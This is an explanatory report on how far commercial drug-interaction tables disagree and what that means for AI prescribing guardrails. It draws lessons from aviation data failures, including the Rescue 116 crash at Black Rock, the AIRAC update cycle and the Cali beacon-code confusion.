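### How much the tables overlap

The best-known comparison of American tables is now almost ten years old. *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) examined First Databank, Micromedex and Multum. It matched the drugs through RxNorm and counted pairs of specific products, so two strengths of the same tablet counted separately. First Databank had 1.6 million pairs, Micromedex 4.5 million and Multum 4.8 million. Together the tables held 8.6 million different pairs, of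 which 79% appeared in only one table and 5% in all three. On a set of prescriptions, First Databank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145.

The tables agreed much better on the most dangerous pairs. When Fung and colleagues tested them against a list of highly significant interactions from the federal office for health information technology, each table would have produced at least 99.8% of the alerts the list called for. The severity grades agreed more often than they disagreed, especially for contraindicated pairs. *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions* reports less agreement in an earlier study of four references, in which 406 interactions had the highest grade in at least one reference but only nine were "major" in all four.

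Later studies in other countries again found little overlap:

| Study | Tables compared | What the researchers counted | In only one table | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million pairs of products | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, French table, Micromedex | 121,351 pairs of ingredients | 78% | 5.7% |
| Coumau and colleagues | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 interactions of six blood thinners | 63.8% | 13.2% |
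| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 pairs found in 130 prescriptions | 69.9% | 9.4% |

These figures do not show whether agreement has improved over time, because the studies compared different tables and counted different things. The tables also disagree partly because they cover different drugs. The BNF and the French table include only medicines licensed in their own countries, and Micromedex covers almost twice as many ingredients as either. When Kontsioti and colleagues counted only pairs drawn from the 690 ingredients that all three tables cover, the share of pairs listed in all three rose from 5.7% to 15.6%, but more than half still appeared in only one. They also collected the tables at different times between 2018 and 2020, so updates may explain a few of the differences.

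The study by Shareef and colleagues is small and drew its patients from a single hospital in the United Arab Emirates, but it shows how much the grades can differ for the same drug pairs. Of the 107 pairs in all three tables, Lexicomp graded 16% as major, Drugs.com 22% and Micromedex 61%.

### Errors or different thresholds

The tables may differ because they contain mistakes, or because some editors require more evidence or greater danger than others before they list a pair of drugs or give it a high grade.

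The tables certainly contain some mistakes. The BNF's co-trimoxazole entry was one, and Kontsioti and colleagues found several important omissions. For instance, Micromedex had no entry for the antifungal voriconazole with tadalafil, although voriconazole raises the amount of tadalafil in the body. The antidepressant paroxetine with the painkiller tramadol had the lowest grade in the French table, but was graded severe in the BNF and major in Micromedex. ANSM raised the pair's grade by two levels, to "not recommended", in the 2020 version of the French table.

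However, the differences mostly run in one direction. If mistakes were the main cause, each table would probably be the stricter one about equally often. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found that Stockley's, a reference work on interactions, graded 37.4% of its pairs as severe, while MediQ graded only 0.9% as severe. 110 pairs were severe in Stockley's but mild in MediQ. Micromedex was similarly stricter than the other two tables in the study by Shareef and colleagues.

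The Swiss comparison also points to thresholds as a source of disagreement. When at least two of the tables listed an interaction, they nearly always agreed on how it works in the body, with only 16 exceptions. They agreed much less on how risky it is. Coumau and colleagues converted the tables' scales, which had four, five and six grades, into three levels of risk, then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.40 for high-risk interactions but only about 0.05 for moderate and low-risk ones. Some of this disagreement may come from the conversion. Of the three suppliers, only Lexi-Interact's published its procedure for grading severity, so outsiders can't easily check how the other two assign grades.

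Some studies probably overstate the disagreement about severity. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, which used the drug list of a Bangkok hospital, reports that Micromedex and Drugs.com gave the same severity for only 37% of the 1,285 pairs listed in at least one of them. But Micromedex listed 724 pairs and Drugs.com 1,122, so only 561 were in both. The two gave the same severity for 481 of those, or 86%.

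Different thresholds and drug coverage therefore probably account for most of the disagreement. These comparisons don't show how many mistakes remain, because the researchers compared the tables with one another and not with patient outcomes. A drug pair that appears in only one table could be a danger the other suppliers missed or a false alarm.

Disagreement between tables makes it difficult to write regression tests for a bought table, since a test needs a known right answer. Pairs that every supplier calls contraindicated are good test cases, because a checker that allows one of them is almost certainly faulty. Fung and colleagues suggest that some of these pairs could be added to the federal list. For most other pairs, the hospital has to decide what it wants the checker to do and test against that decision.

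### Warnings that doctors override

Suppliers have a reason to set their thresholds low, because they could be sued if they leave out a pair and a patient is harmed, while doctors have to deal with the unnecessary warnings. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial tables may include too many pairs for this reason. The American agency for health care research also blames fear of liability (AHRQ, 2023). It reports that most systems only check whether two listed drugs appear together, and that the resulting alerts are inappropriate more often than not.

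Doctors override 33% to 96% of these alerts, according to estimates cited in Merative's policy. But an override does not prove that the warning was wrong. In the study by Shareef and colleagues, 66% of the interactions that Micromedex flagged came with advice to monitor the patient, as did 71% of Lexicomp's and 81% of Drugs.com's. A doctor who dismisses such an alert, continues the prescription and orders a blood test has followed the advice, but the log may show only an override.

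A hospital that turned on every warning would get many alerts. *Prevalence, predictors, and clinical relevance of drug–drug interactions in outpatient prescribing* reports that 46% of the prescriptions in a national outpatient set contained at least one listed interaction and 36% contained a major one, but only 4.7% contained a contraindicated combination.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by hiding some types, but they may get little help in deciding which. Wolters Kluwer's *Learn About Medi-Span* describes controls for this and includes a disclaimer that the company is not in a position to advise whether using them is safe.

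### Choosing a table for an AI guardrail

Suppliers have begun offering their tables to AI agent developers. In February 2026 Wolters Kluwer (2026) gave selected developers access to Medi-Span through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. First Databank released a similar service in April, according to HLTH's *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (2026). In Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*, a Wolters Kluwer vice president names interaction screening as one of the first likely uses.

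A doctor who knows that Micromedex grades strictly can allow for it, but a guardrail applies the same rule to every entry. For example, Micromedex grades the combination of the blood thinner apixaban and amiodarone, the heart drug from the Brigham's faulty alert, as major. A guardrail that blocks all major interactions would block this pair, although the advice in the same entry is only to monitor the patient. Lexicomp and Drugs.com grade the pair as moderate, so the same guardrail would allow it if it used either of those tables. A developer could avoid some of these unnecessary blocks by basing the rule on the advice as well as the severity. Developers who change suppliers should also review their rules, because the same grade can mean a different level of danger in the new table.

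The evidence suggests that the tables disagree mainly because they use different thresholds, so most of what a second table adds is probably warnings that the first supplier's editors chose to leave out. It makes more sense to look for one table whose threshold suits the guardrail's task. A guardrail that blocks prescriptions needs a higher threshold than one that adds a note for the doctor. A second table would be a valuable safeguard if most of the disagreement came from mistakes, since two suppliers would rarely make the same one.

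The figures from Fung and colleagues give a rough idea of how many alerts a combined table would produce. A checker that used all three of their tables would produce at least 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, the number from Micromedex alone, and at most 254, the sum of all three. Combining the tables would add almost no alerts from the federal list, because each table alone already produced at least 99.8% of them.

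Combining helps more when the tables are weak. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, tested two free tables, one from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and one from DrugBank, a database not designed mainly for clinical use. They checked both against the 360 pairs on the federal list and a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area. Their counts also show what would happen if a checker flagged pairs found in either table, or only pairs found in both:

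| Pairs the checker flags | Critical pairs covered, out of 360 | Interactions flagged in the prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the Veterans Affairs table | 207 | 808,285 |
| Those in DrugBank | 211 | 1,170,693 |
| Those in either table | 272 | 1,596,145 |
| Only those in both tables | 146 | 382,833 |

Warning about a drug pair when either table lists it raises coverage of the critical pairs from less than 60% to 76%, with 36% more warnings than DrugBank gives alone. Warning only when both tables list the pair removes most of the warnings but misses 214 of the 360 critical pairs. Peters and colleagues also tested Multum, a commercial table, which covered 91% of the critical pairs, more than the other two tables combined.

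That 91% is lower than the at least 99.8% that Fung and colleagues reported, probably largely because the two teams counted differently. Peters and colleagues counted every pair once, while Fung and colleagues counted alerts in prescriptions, where a common pair appears many times. A table can therefore produce nearly all the expected alerts and still lack some rare but dangerous pairs.

Merging tables can also lose entries. Peters and colleagues had to drop 1,379 of the 10,831 interactions in the Veterans Affairs table because they could not match 38 of its drugs to RxNorm. Some of those entries pointed to codes that RxNorm had retired. The government stopped providing the Veterans Affairs interaction data in November 2014, although several medication apps had been using it.

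A second table may be more useful for checking the first than for producing alerts. An operator could list the pairs that the second table grades as most dangerous but that are missing from the first, then ask a pharmacist to examine each. This need not take long if the second supplier uses its top grade sparingly. In the multiple sclerosis study, MediQ graded ten pairs as severe, and only three were missing from Stockley's.

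## A helicopter warning system with an island missing from its map

On the night of 14 March 2017, the Irish Coast Guard helicopter Rescue 116 flew into Black Rock, a small island off the west coast of Ireland. All four people on board died. The helicopter carried a system that warns pilots of high ground by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map, but the map did not include the island. Ireland's official aeronautical chart and the crew's route guide both showed the island, and a pilot at their company had noticed the gap in the system's map almost four years earlier.

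The main source on the crash is the final report of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU), *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021). It covers the warning system, the other maps on board and the management of CHC Ireland, which flew the helicopter for the Coast Guard.

### How a terrain warning system uses its map

Rescue 116 had an enhanced ground proximity warning system made by Honeywell. The system gets the helicopter's position from a satellite receiver and combines it with air pressure and radar measurements to work out the height above sea level. It then compares the path ahead with its stored data on terrain and obstacles. If the path comes too close to either, warning lights come on and a recorded voice sounds an alert. The system can also show the stored terrain on a cockpit screen, so pilots can look for high ground before any alert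 sounds.

A second group of alerts works without a map. Several use a radar altimeter, which measures the distance straight down to the surface. They can warn pilots that the ground is rising beneath them, but an island with steep cliffs barely changes this measurement until the aircraft is over it. The system depends on its stored data to warn pilots about ground ahead.

An island missing from the data looks like open sea, much as a missing pair in a drug interaction table looks like a safe one. The system can't treat every empty area as dangerous, because most of the sea really is empty.

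Pilots who fly low on purpose can switch the system to a low-altitude mode, which gives fewer alerts. At 120 knots (about 220 km/h), this mode cuts the distance the system looks ahead from 1.1 nautical miles to 0.75, or about 1.4 km. The distance shrinks further below 100 knots, and at 70 knots the system stops looking ahead. Rescue 116's crew selected this mode about 18 minutes before the crash, and the helicopter was flying at 77 knots when it hit the island. In its manual, Honeywell told pilots not to use the mode when flying on instruments, except on approaches to offshore platforms. CHC also allowed it for low-level rescue work in its own manual.

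### The flight

Rescue 116 was supporting a second helicopter that was picking up a fisherman with an injured thumb from a boat about 140 nautical miles offshore. The crew left Dublin just after 11 p.m. and decided on the way to refuel at Blacksod, a helipad on the west coast. AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022), an account in the aviation press, reports that the commander had been awake for 18 hours and the co-pilot for 17. The commander said she had not flown in the area for about 15 years.

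The pilots chose a stored route that began at BLKMO, a waypoint (a named position in the navigation computer) about nine nautical miles west of the helipad. BLKMO was right beside Black Rock, which reaches 282 feet including its lighthouse. The pilots flew out over the sea, let the autopilot take the helicopter down to 200 feet, and turned back towards BLKMO.

The co-pilot checked the radar and the terrain display twice. The first time, the helicopter was flying away from the island, so he correctly reported that the way ahead was clear. The second time, about three minutes before the crash, the helicopter was turning back, and he again reported that they were "clear ahead on E GYP WIZZ and radar", using the pilots' nickname for the warning system.

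Less than a minute before the crash, the system gave an "Altitude, altitude" alert, a low-height warning that does not use the map. The commander attributed the alert to a small island at the waypoint. The winchman then saw Black Rock on an infrared camera, about 600 metres ahead. According to the Irish news site The Journal, this was about 13 seconds before impact. He told the commander to turn right, she checked how far to turn, and the co-pilot changed the autopilot setting, but the helicopter did not turn in time.

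### Why the island was missing

Honeywell told the investigators that the island was not in its terrain data and the lighthouse was not in its obstacle data. In a statement quoted by AIN (2017), it explained that its supplier had made the terrain data from topographic maps that did not show Black Rock. Honeywell also looked at SRTM and ASTER, two terrain data sets collected from space. Both included the island but showed it as much lower than it is.

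Switching to either data set would therefore have replaced a missing entry with a wrong one. If the stored height had been well below 200 feet, the display could have indicated that a helicopter at 200 feet would safely clear the island. Later in 2017, pilots were testing a new electronic map that gave Black Rock's height as 46 feet, according to The Irish Times' *Aviation authority asks pilots to help correct charts*. A check that tested only whether the island was on the map would have passed it.

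The lighthouse may have been too short for the obstacle database. The helicopter's flight manual describes the database as a list of known man-made obstacles more than 100 feet high, and the European aviation safety agency, EASA, gave FlightGlobal a similar minimum of 30 metres. The lighthouse is about 50 feet tall, although it stands on a high rock. The database could leave it out and still meet its specification, provided the terrain data included the rock.

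Honeywell's system grew out of one designed for large airliners, which normally fly this low only near a runway. Surveyors have mapped the approaches to airports carefully, and many airlines fly them every day. The AAIU notes that several airlines and the airport would probably notice and report an error there. The missing island would not endanger an airliner cruising thousands of feet above Black Rock. A rescue helicopter needs far more detail over remote coasts, where few other pilots are likely to notice mistakes. CHC was the only company that used its route guide, and nobody recorded how often crews flew each route.

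Suppliers can add data for low-flying aircraft. Oil IT Journal's *Hazard database* describes an earlier update to Honeywell's helicopter data that added 5,000 oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico and 4,000 structures on land in Europe. Honeywell also offers a high-resolution terrain database for military transport crews who fly low. It updates this database twice a year and provides it only to approved countries. The older military version, which comes with new units, has gaps in its terrain data and receives no updates.

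### The other maps on board

The helicopter's moving map, which shows its position on a chart, did not cover Black Rock either. CHC's supplier could not get the Irish charts in digital form, so it scanned paper ones. When the investigators flew in another CHC helicopter, they saw that the scanned chart ended before the island and that BLKMO appeared on a blank white margin. CHC had no process for approving these charts and had given crews no guidance on flying beyond their edge.

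A laptop in the cabin held more detailed maps from Ordnance Survey Ireland, the national mapping agency, but they showed plain blue where the island should have been. The agency told the investigators that the original request, in 2012, was for maps of inland and mountainous areas, where rescuers often receive a grid reference or a local place name. Its detailed mapping stopped about four kilometres east of Black Rock. The maps were suitable for finding an injured hiker but not for checking whether a stretch of sea was clear. The blue was also more misleading than the white margin on the moving map, because it looked like open water rather than the end of a map.

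CHC had tested the laptop maps in December 2012 by checking that known positions, and the helicopter's own position in flight, appeared in the right places. This test could show that the maps lined up correctly, but not that they were complete. CHC said it had not thought it necessary to check the content of maps from the official agency. After the crash, CHC introduced procedures for recording new map versions, but these do not include checking the content.

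The radar did not use a stored map and might have detected the island. However, the cockpit screen used magenta for strong radar returns from land, the waypoint marker and the route line. The marker for BLKMO lay almost on top of Black Rock, and the AAIU concluded that the marker had probably hidden the island's radar return.

The paper route guide did include the island. Its hazard list began with "Black Rock Lighthouse 310'", while the accompanying chart gave the height as 282 feet. CHC said its policy was to add 10% to obstacle heights, but it could not produce a written procedure. The chart marked the lighthouse with a small red dot, which was partly covered by the cross for the waypoint. The guide gave no minimum heights for this route.

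The guide contained other errors that a simple check could have found. The first and last legs of the route joined the same two points, but the guide gave their lengths as six miles and three miles. The introduction called the guide "a work in progress" and advised caution until the routes had been proven. CHC had no procedure for tracking updates to individual copies. The copy at the Dublin base differed from the one CHC gave the investigators, who could not establish which version was in the helicopter.

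Both pilots reviewed the route, but neither mentioned the island. The aviation safety library SKYbrary's summary of the investigation, *S92, manoeuvring, near Black Rock Western Ireland, 2017*, says they probably believed the route would keep them clear of obstacles. Nobody at CHC knew for certain why the route began beside the island. Some staff thought the designer wanted crews to know where Black Rock was. Others thought it was because crews using older navigation equipment had needed to fly over a landmark to correct its position.

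The navigation computer stored every waypoint the same way, whether it marked a destination or a danger. When a wind turbine went up near a low-level route in Dublin in 2014, CHC's staff had been reluctant to add it as a waypoint because a crew might select it and fly towards it.

### The warnings in 2013

On 26 June 2013, a CHC pilot emailed colleagues that Black Rock's lighthouse did not appear in the warning system. The pilot called it an "obvious hazard" and suggested warning other crews, according to The Irish Times' *Concerns raised about warning system years before Rescue 116 crash*. Two days later, a pilot told Honeywell that "a few islands and lighthouses" were missing and asked whether the company could add them. Honeywell promised to look into the matter but closed it in March 2015 without changing anything. The AAIU found no evidence that any of the eight CHC employees who received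 copies of the message had followed it up.

Honeywell later told the investigators that it had found no evidence of receiving "specific actionable data" on what to add. *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash* (Parsons, 2021) attributes a similar remark to CHC, and adds that the pilot had replied when Honeywell asked for details. CHC said that the pilot should have used its internal safety reporting system. The Irish Aviation Authority, the national regulator, said after the crash that it had no role in the warning system's data, which were a matter for the operator and the supplier.

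The message to Honeywell was vague, but the email two days earlier had named Black Rock and given its height as 310 feet. CHC therefore had most of the information Honeywell needed. CHC could also have warned its crews or moved the waypoint without waiting for Honeywell.

A formal report might not have been enough either. According to SKYbrary, crews had reported problems with several routes through the safety reporting system, and CHC closed those reports without checking that anyone had corrected the routes. Updating the guide was a secondary duty for staff whose main job was rescue work, so corrections could be delayed while they were on leave or on a mission.

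AIN reports that crews with recent local experience flew well above Black Rock, sometimes at 900 feet or more. Because these crews avoided the danger, the missing entry may have seemed less urgent at bases where staff knew about it, but their local knowledge did not protect a Dublin-based crew.

Black Rock was probably not the only obstacle missing from the map. Graham Liddy, a former head of engineering at the AAIU, warned in the Irish Examiner's *Another R116 tragedy 'could happen'* that if one was missing, there could be more. The 2013 message to Honeywell had already mentioned several.

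### Would a complete database have prevented the crash?

The AAIU concluded that the accident probably happened because the helicopter was flying at 200 feet, at night and in poor weather, while the crew did not know that an obstacle lay on the way to their first waypoint. The missing map data were one of 12 contributory causes. Others included the position of the waypoint, the lack of minimum heights, the crew's long hours awake, weaknesses in CHC's safety management, and confusion over which state body should oversee rescue flights. The findings suggest that complete data would have given the crew another chance to notice the island, but they do not establish that this would have saved them.

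Even with the island in the data, a spoken alert might well have come too late at that speed in low-altitude mode. If the look-ahead distance in that mode shrinks steadily from 0.75 nautical miles at 100 knots to zero at 70 knots, the system would have looked about 320 metres ahead at 77 knots. With the wind behind it, the helicopter was covering the ground at about 90 knots, or 46 metres per second, so the crew would have had about seven seconds to react. The winchman's warning gave them about 13 seconds. The system may not reduce the distance steadily, which would change the estimate, and pilots might react faster to an automatic alarm than to a colleague's suggestion.

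The terrain display could have helped more. The crew were already using it to look for obstacles, and the helicopter flew towards Black Rock for more than a minute after the turn. If the map had included the island at its correct height, the display could have shown it while there was still time to climb or turn. The crew could still have missed it. CHC's usual screen layout drew the planned route over the terrain, so the waypoint marker might have covered part of the island, as it probably did on the radar.

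The AAIU had recommended in April 2017, a month after the crash, that CHC review all its route guides. In its final recommendations, summarized by SKYbrary, the AAIU asked CHC to teach crews the limits of the warning system and to follow Honeywell's guidance on low-altitude mode. It also asked CHC to make sure its electronic maps were suitable, current and complete enough for their intended use. It recommended that the Irish regulator require operators with exemptions from the normal flight rules to state a minimum height for each leg of their routes.

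The regulator asked pilots in 2017 to report errors in its charts, after admitting that they showed some lighthouses in the wrong place. It also had the mapping agency confirm Black Rock's position and height, and its 2019 charts give the height as 262 feet instead of 282. EASA told FlightGlobal in 2017 that it considered existing terrain warning systems adequate, but was discussing possible improvements with the helicopter industry and national regulators.

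### Three delays in updating an airliner's terrain data

More frequent updates would not have helped Rescue 116, because Honeywell's source did not contain the island. For airliners, a more common worry is that correct data will go out of date as builders put up towers and airports move runways. IATA, the airlines' trade association, examined this problem in August 2022 in *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, which draws on two workshops with manufacturers and on comments from airlines. It identifies three delays between a change on the ground and a correct warning in the cockpit.

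The first delay occurs when a state is slow to publish the change. Some announcements of airport changes also lack details of the runway layout. States often do not announce when obstacles are removed, so a tower that no longer exists can stay in the data and cause false alarms.

Manufacturers add a second delay because they release new databases at their own intervals. An airline with several types of aircraft may have to follow several schedules. It usually can't choose one data supplier for the whole fleet, because the maker of each warning system decides where the data come from.

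The airline then has to install the update. One large European operator said it typically needs a month to update all its aircraft of a single type, while a smaller operator aims to finish in a week. Newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 can receive the data over a wireless or mobile phone network. On older aircraft, a mechanic has to update a memory card in the cockpit. The new software counts as a new aircraft part, so the job needs a work order, certification and a formal release before the aircraft can fly.

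Airlines told IATA that they would struggle with updates every 28 days, although aircraft navigation data already follow that cycle. An airline that needs a month to update its fleet would still be installing one release when the next arrived, so its aircraft would never all have the latest data. Manufacturers did not expect more frequent releases to raise their costs, but airlines could face higher charges for data and more maintenance work. More frequent releases would also not fix the delay when a state publishes changes late.

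Until an update arrives, pilots rely on official notices about temporary hazards and recent changes. IATA doubts that these notices are a good substitute, because crews receive so many that they can miss an important one. Manufacturers also copy some notices into their databases, and a notice may expire before the airline installs the next update, leaving another stale entry.

Some aircraft also use the terrain database to check that they are on a runway. If a new runway is missing from the data, the crew may hear "On taxiway, on taxiway" while accelerating for takeoff. IATA warns that crews who hear these false alerts can get used to ignoring them, much as doctors override drug warnings. Some airlines instruct crews to dismiss terrain alerts in certain circumstances. IATA does not estimate how often a crew has ignored a real warning for this reason.

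At the time of the assessment, IATA's safety audit manual recommended, but did not require, that airlines periodically check whether their terrain data were current and suited their routes and airports. IATA considered making the check mandatory, and suggested a rule that accounts for each airline's risks and lets the airline justify its own update schedule.

Somebody has to compare an operator's data with its routes to find out whether the data suit the places where it flies. Updating the data on a fixed schedule would not show this. CHC had only 29 routes in its guide, and three of them began close to a high obstacle. Comparing the data for those three starting points with the official chart would have been enough to find that Black Rock was missing.

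## How aircraft navigation data are certified and replaced every 28 days

An airliner's flight computer stores the positions of runways, radio beacons and waypoints, along with the routes that connect them. Pilots select a beacon or waypoint by its code, and the computer steers towards the stored position. The computer depends on a reference table just as a checker does, although it doesn't block or flag anything. Navigation data are controlled more strictly than hospitals' drug codes. They follow one international schedule, and in Europe their suppliers need a certificate. Manufacturers set their own update schedules for terrain databases, like the one that lacked Black Rock.

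### One waypoint, from publication to cockpit

ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018), a standard from the United Nations aviation agency, sets out the rules for this schedule, called AIRAC (aeronautical information regulation and control). Countries must schedule significant changes that affect navigation databases for one of a series of common dates, 28 days apart. The rule covers new codes for radio beacons as well as new positions. At the Brigham, by contrast, the code for amiodarone changed and nobody updated the alert that relied on it.

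Suppose a country wants to move TELDO, a fictitious waypoint on the way into an airport, three miles north. It picks 21 January 2027, which is an AIRAC date. The other dates follow from that choice:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | The national information service sends out the new position, 42 days ahead |
| 24 December 2026 | The notice has reached everyone who needs it, 28 days ahead |
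| 21 January 2027 | The waypoint moves |
| 18 February 2027 | The country may move it again |

For a major change, such as a new runway at an international airport, ICAO recommends that the notice arrive 56 days before the change takes effect. The work starts even earlier, because someone has to design the new route and submit it. Airservices Australia's *Document amendment calendar* sets a cut-off date for each cycle and tells contributors to leave time before that date to verify the change.

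The data supplier and the airline have four weeks between them, starting on 24 December, to prepare and load the new data. The supplier converts the published position into ARINC 424, the industry's standard format for navigation data. The result must then be packaged for each type of flight computer before the airline loads it into every aircraft. Many flight computers hold two databases at once, so mechanics can load the new one early and the crew can switch to it on the day it takes effect.

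AIRAC prevents stale entries by delaying the change itself until the data have arrived, whereas most other efforts try to deliver the data faster. TELDO's old position stays correct until 21 January, when everyone switches to the new one together. ICAO considers this essential because pilots, controllers, flight computers and charts all need the same information. But the method works only if somebody controls when the change happens. A country can wait six weeks to move a waypoint, but a drug regulator can't postpone a lethal interaction it has just discovered.

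Two smaller rules make the schedule easier to rely on. Once a change takes effect, the country may not alter the information again for at least 28 days, unless the change was temporary. A country with nothing to publish must also say so at least one cycle ahead. Otherwise, a supplier that received nothing couldn't tell whether nothing had changed or a message had gone missing. For Afghanistan in late 2024, *AIRAC Publications*, a tracking page run by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, recorded no publication for 31 October, an amendment for 28 November and no publication for 26 December.

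Not every change follows the 28-day schedule. Sudden changes, such as a broken beacon, can't wait for the next AIRAC date, so they go out at once as official notices. ICAO recommends, but does not require, using the AIRAC dates for changes to the position, height and lighting of obstacles. This is one reason why information about a tower can reach a cockpit less reliably than information about a waypoint.

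### What each control can catch

Fixed dates prevent people from using different versions of the data, but they don't make the data correct. TCAA's *Aeronautical Data Quality Requirements* (2025), guidance from Tanzania's aviation regulator, covers three quality properties that the international standards require. Accuracy is how close a recorded value is to the true one, and resolution is how finely the value is recorded. Integrity is the degree of assurance that the value has not been lost or altered since its origin. The requirements are stricter where an error would be more dangerous. For example, a runway threshold must be accurate to within 1 metre, but a waypoint on an ordinary route only to within 100 metres.

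Countries don't always meet these standards. EU Regulation 2017/373, the main European law on air traffic services, requires them to mark the data that fall short. *Data quality requirements*, a page from the Norwegian airport and air traffic company Avinor, links to a spreadsheet of such data and of data published before the law took effect. Marking doubtful entries lets users know which values to treat with caution, although it doesn't correct them. Few of the drug interaction tables mark doubtful entries as explicitly.

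The same law requires the national information service to use error detection when it sends or stores digital data. The usual method is a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. The sender calculates it and sends it with the file, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two results differ, something changed on the way.

A simple checksum could be the remainder after dividing by 97. If TELDO's new latitude is 54°04′10″, the sender divides 540410 by 97 and sends the remainder, 23, with the file. If a fault changes the number to 540310, the receiver gets 20 instead and rejects the file. Real systems use a more complex form of division, often with about 4.3 billion possible results, so a damaged file will almost never produce the same checksum by accident.

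But if the surveyor wrote down 540310 in the first place, the sender and receiver both calculate 20, and the wrong latitude passes. A checksum can only detect changes made after it was calculated, so people have to catch earlier errors by comparing the value with something else. The European rules require a second, independent check of any data typed in by hand. That check could catch a slip like the analyst's "minor" for "severe" in the Brenavil example, but it would not help if the surveyor had measured the wrong spot.

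Suppliers can introduce their own errors when they convert the data. The processing standard, called RTCA DO-200B in the United States and EUROCAE ED-76A in Europe, covers each stage from receiving the data to distributing the finished database. The supplier has to define the quality it needs, check its work along the way and keep records that trace entries to their source. If TELDO turned up in the wrong place, these records should show whether the country or the supplier had made the mistake.

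In January 2019, a compulsory certificate for suppliers replaced a voluntary European scheme, according to *EASA Decisions on Management of Aeronautical Databases / Part-DAT*, a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance. EASA stresses in *Is a DAT certificate issued per organisation or per office?* that it certifies the organisation, not the data, and that following ED-76A is only one way to meet some of the requirements. A certificate is therefore evidence that a supplier has sound procedures, but the supplier can still pass on a mistake in the data it receives from a country.

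The certificate also covers whether a database is compatible with the equipment that will read it. EASA's *Aeronautical Database Suppliers* explains that a supplier with a "Type 2" certificate may deliver directly to airlines, but only for equipment it has shown to be compatible with its databases. The supplier must also agree the quality requirements with the company that designed the equipment. EASA's *Service Provision Conditions* (2022) for the manufacturer CMC Electronics lists the CMA-900 flight management system by individual hardware and software part numbers. The compatibility requirement guards against the computer misreading a file whose entries are all correct. No comparable approval covers a hospital that connects a new interaction table to its prescribing software.

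EASA's *What kind of data providers need to be certified* applies the certification requirement to databases that affect safety on certified aircraft equipment, and exempts some databases that operators use and monitor under their own responsibility. The laptop maps on Rescue 116 would probably have been exempt.

### Flying with an expired database

Airlines sometimes miss an update. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, publishes lists of items that are allowed to be out of order when an airliner departs. For many aircraft types, an airline may fly with an expired navigation database for up to ten days under three conditions. Somebody must check the waypoints against current charts before departure. The airline must have a procedure for confirming that the radio beacons on the route are working and suitable. The crew must tune the radios for the approach by hand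 and confirm that they have the right beacon.

These conditions make the crew rely on current sources instead of the old table. In the TELDO example, checking the table against the chart would show the crew that the waypoint had moved. A total ban would be safer in principle, but it would ground an aircraft even when nearly every entry in its table was still correct. The time limit matters too, because each missed cycle adds more changes to find by hand.

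European rules require airlines to load current, unaltered databases on time. An airline that finds a dangerous error must report it to the supplier, warn its crews and make sure nobody uses the affected data.

### Two beacons called R

A crew can also go wrong with a database that is current and accurate. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain while descending towards Cali in Colombia, and 159 of the 163 people on board died. Official investigators recovered the flight computer's memory and found that its navigation data were up to date, with stored beacon positions within a tenth of a mile of the reference data (Aeronautica Civil, *AA965 Cali Accident Report*, 1996).

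Colombia had given the code R to two beacons about 130 miles apart, Rozo near Cali and Romeo in Bogotá. Navigation databases can't hold two items under the same identifier. They normally distinguish beacons that share a code by adding a country code, but these two were in the same country. Jeppesen, the database supplier, followed the ARINC 424 rules and kept R for Romeo, because Bogotá and its airport were larger, and stored Rozo as ROZO. The approach chart, which Jeppesen also supplied, still showed Rozo as R.

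The controller at Cali offered the crew a straight approach to a different runway than they had planned for. They accepted, which left them little time to prepare. One of the pilots then entered R to fly directly to Rozo. The computer listed 12 beacons with that code, nearest first, and the pilot chose the top one, Romeo. Rozo was much closer but was not on the list.

The aircraft turned left towards Bogotá and flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending. When the pilots turned back towards the runway, there were mountains in the way.

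Aeronautica Civil attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had not prepared the approach properly and continued with it despite their confusion. It listed the difference in names as a contributing factor. American Airlines required its pilots to verify the coordinates of a new course and get the other pilot's approval before flying it. Either step might have exposed the mistake, but the crew were in a hurry and did neither. An initial study also suggested that the aircraft might have cleared the trees if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes, which they left extended during their final attempt to climb.

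Every control on the data could have worked perfectly without catching this mistake. The database was the right edition, a checksum would have matched, and the supplier had followed the coding standard. Renaming Rozo solved a problem inside the database, but the new name no longer matched the chart. Somebody could have found the fault on the ground by typing every code on the Cali chart into a flight computer and checking what came up.

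That test would have found other mismatches on the same approach. Two points labelled D-21 and D-16 on the chart appeared as CF19 and FF19 on the computer. Aeronautica Civil recommended that the FAA develop standards to make computer displays match charts as closely as possible. It also recommended that Jeppesen tell airlines about every remaining difference, and that airlines tell their pilots. The second recommendation was quicker to carry out but weaker, because it relied on a busy crew remembering an exception. American had already trained its pilots on the dangers of flying in Latin America, and the training did not prevent the crash.

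### Two waypoints called DVL

The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the British aviation regulator appointed, estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world still share a code with another waypoint. International standards reduce the risk by calling for wide distances between waypoints with the same code. A pilot who picks the nearest one will then usually be right, but the distance doesn't help software that compares only the letters.

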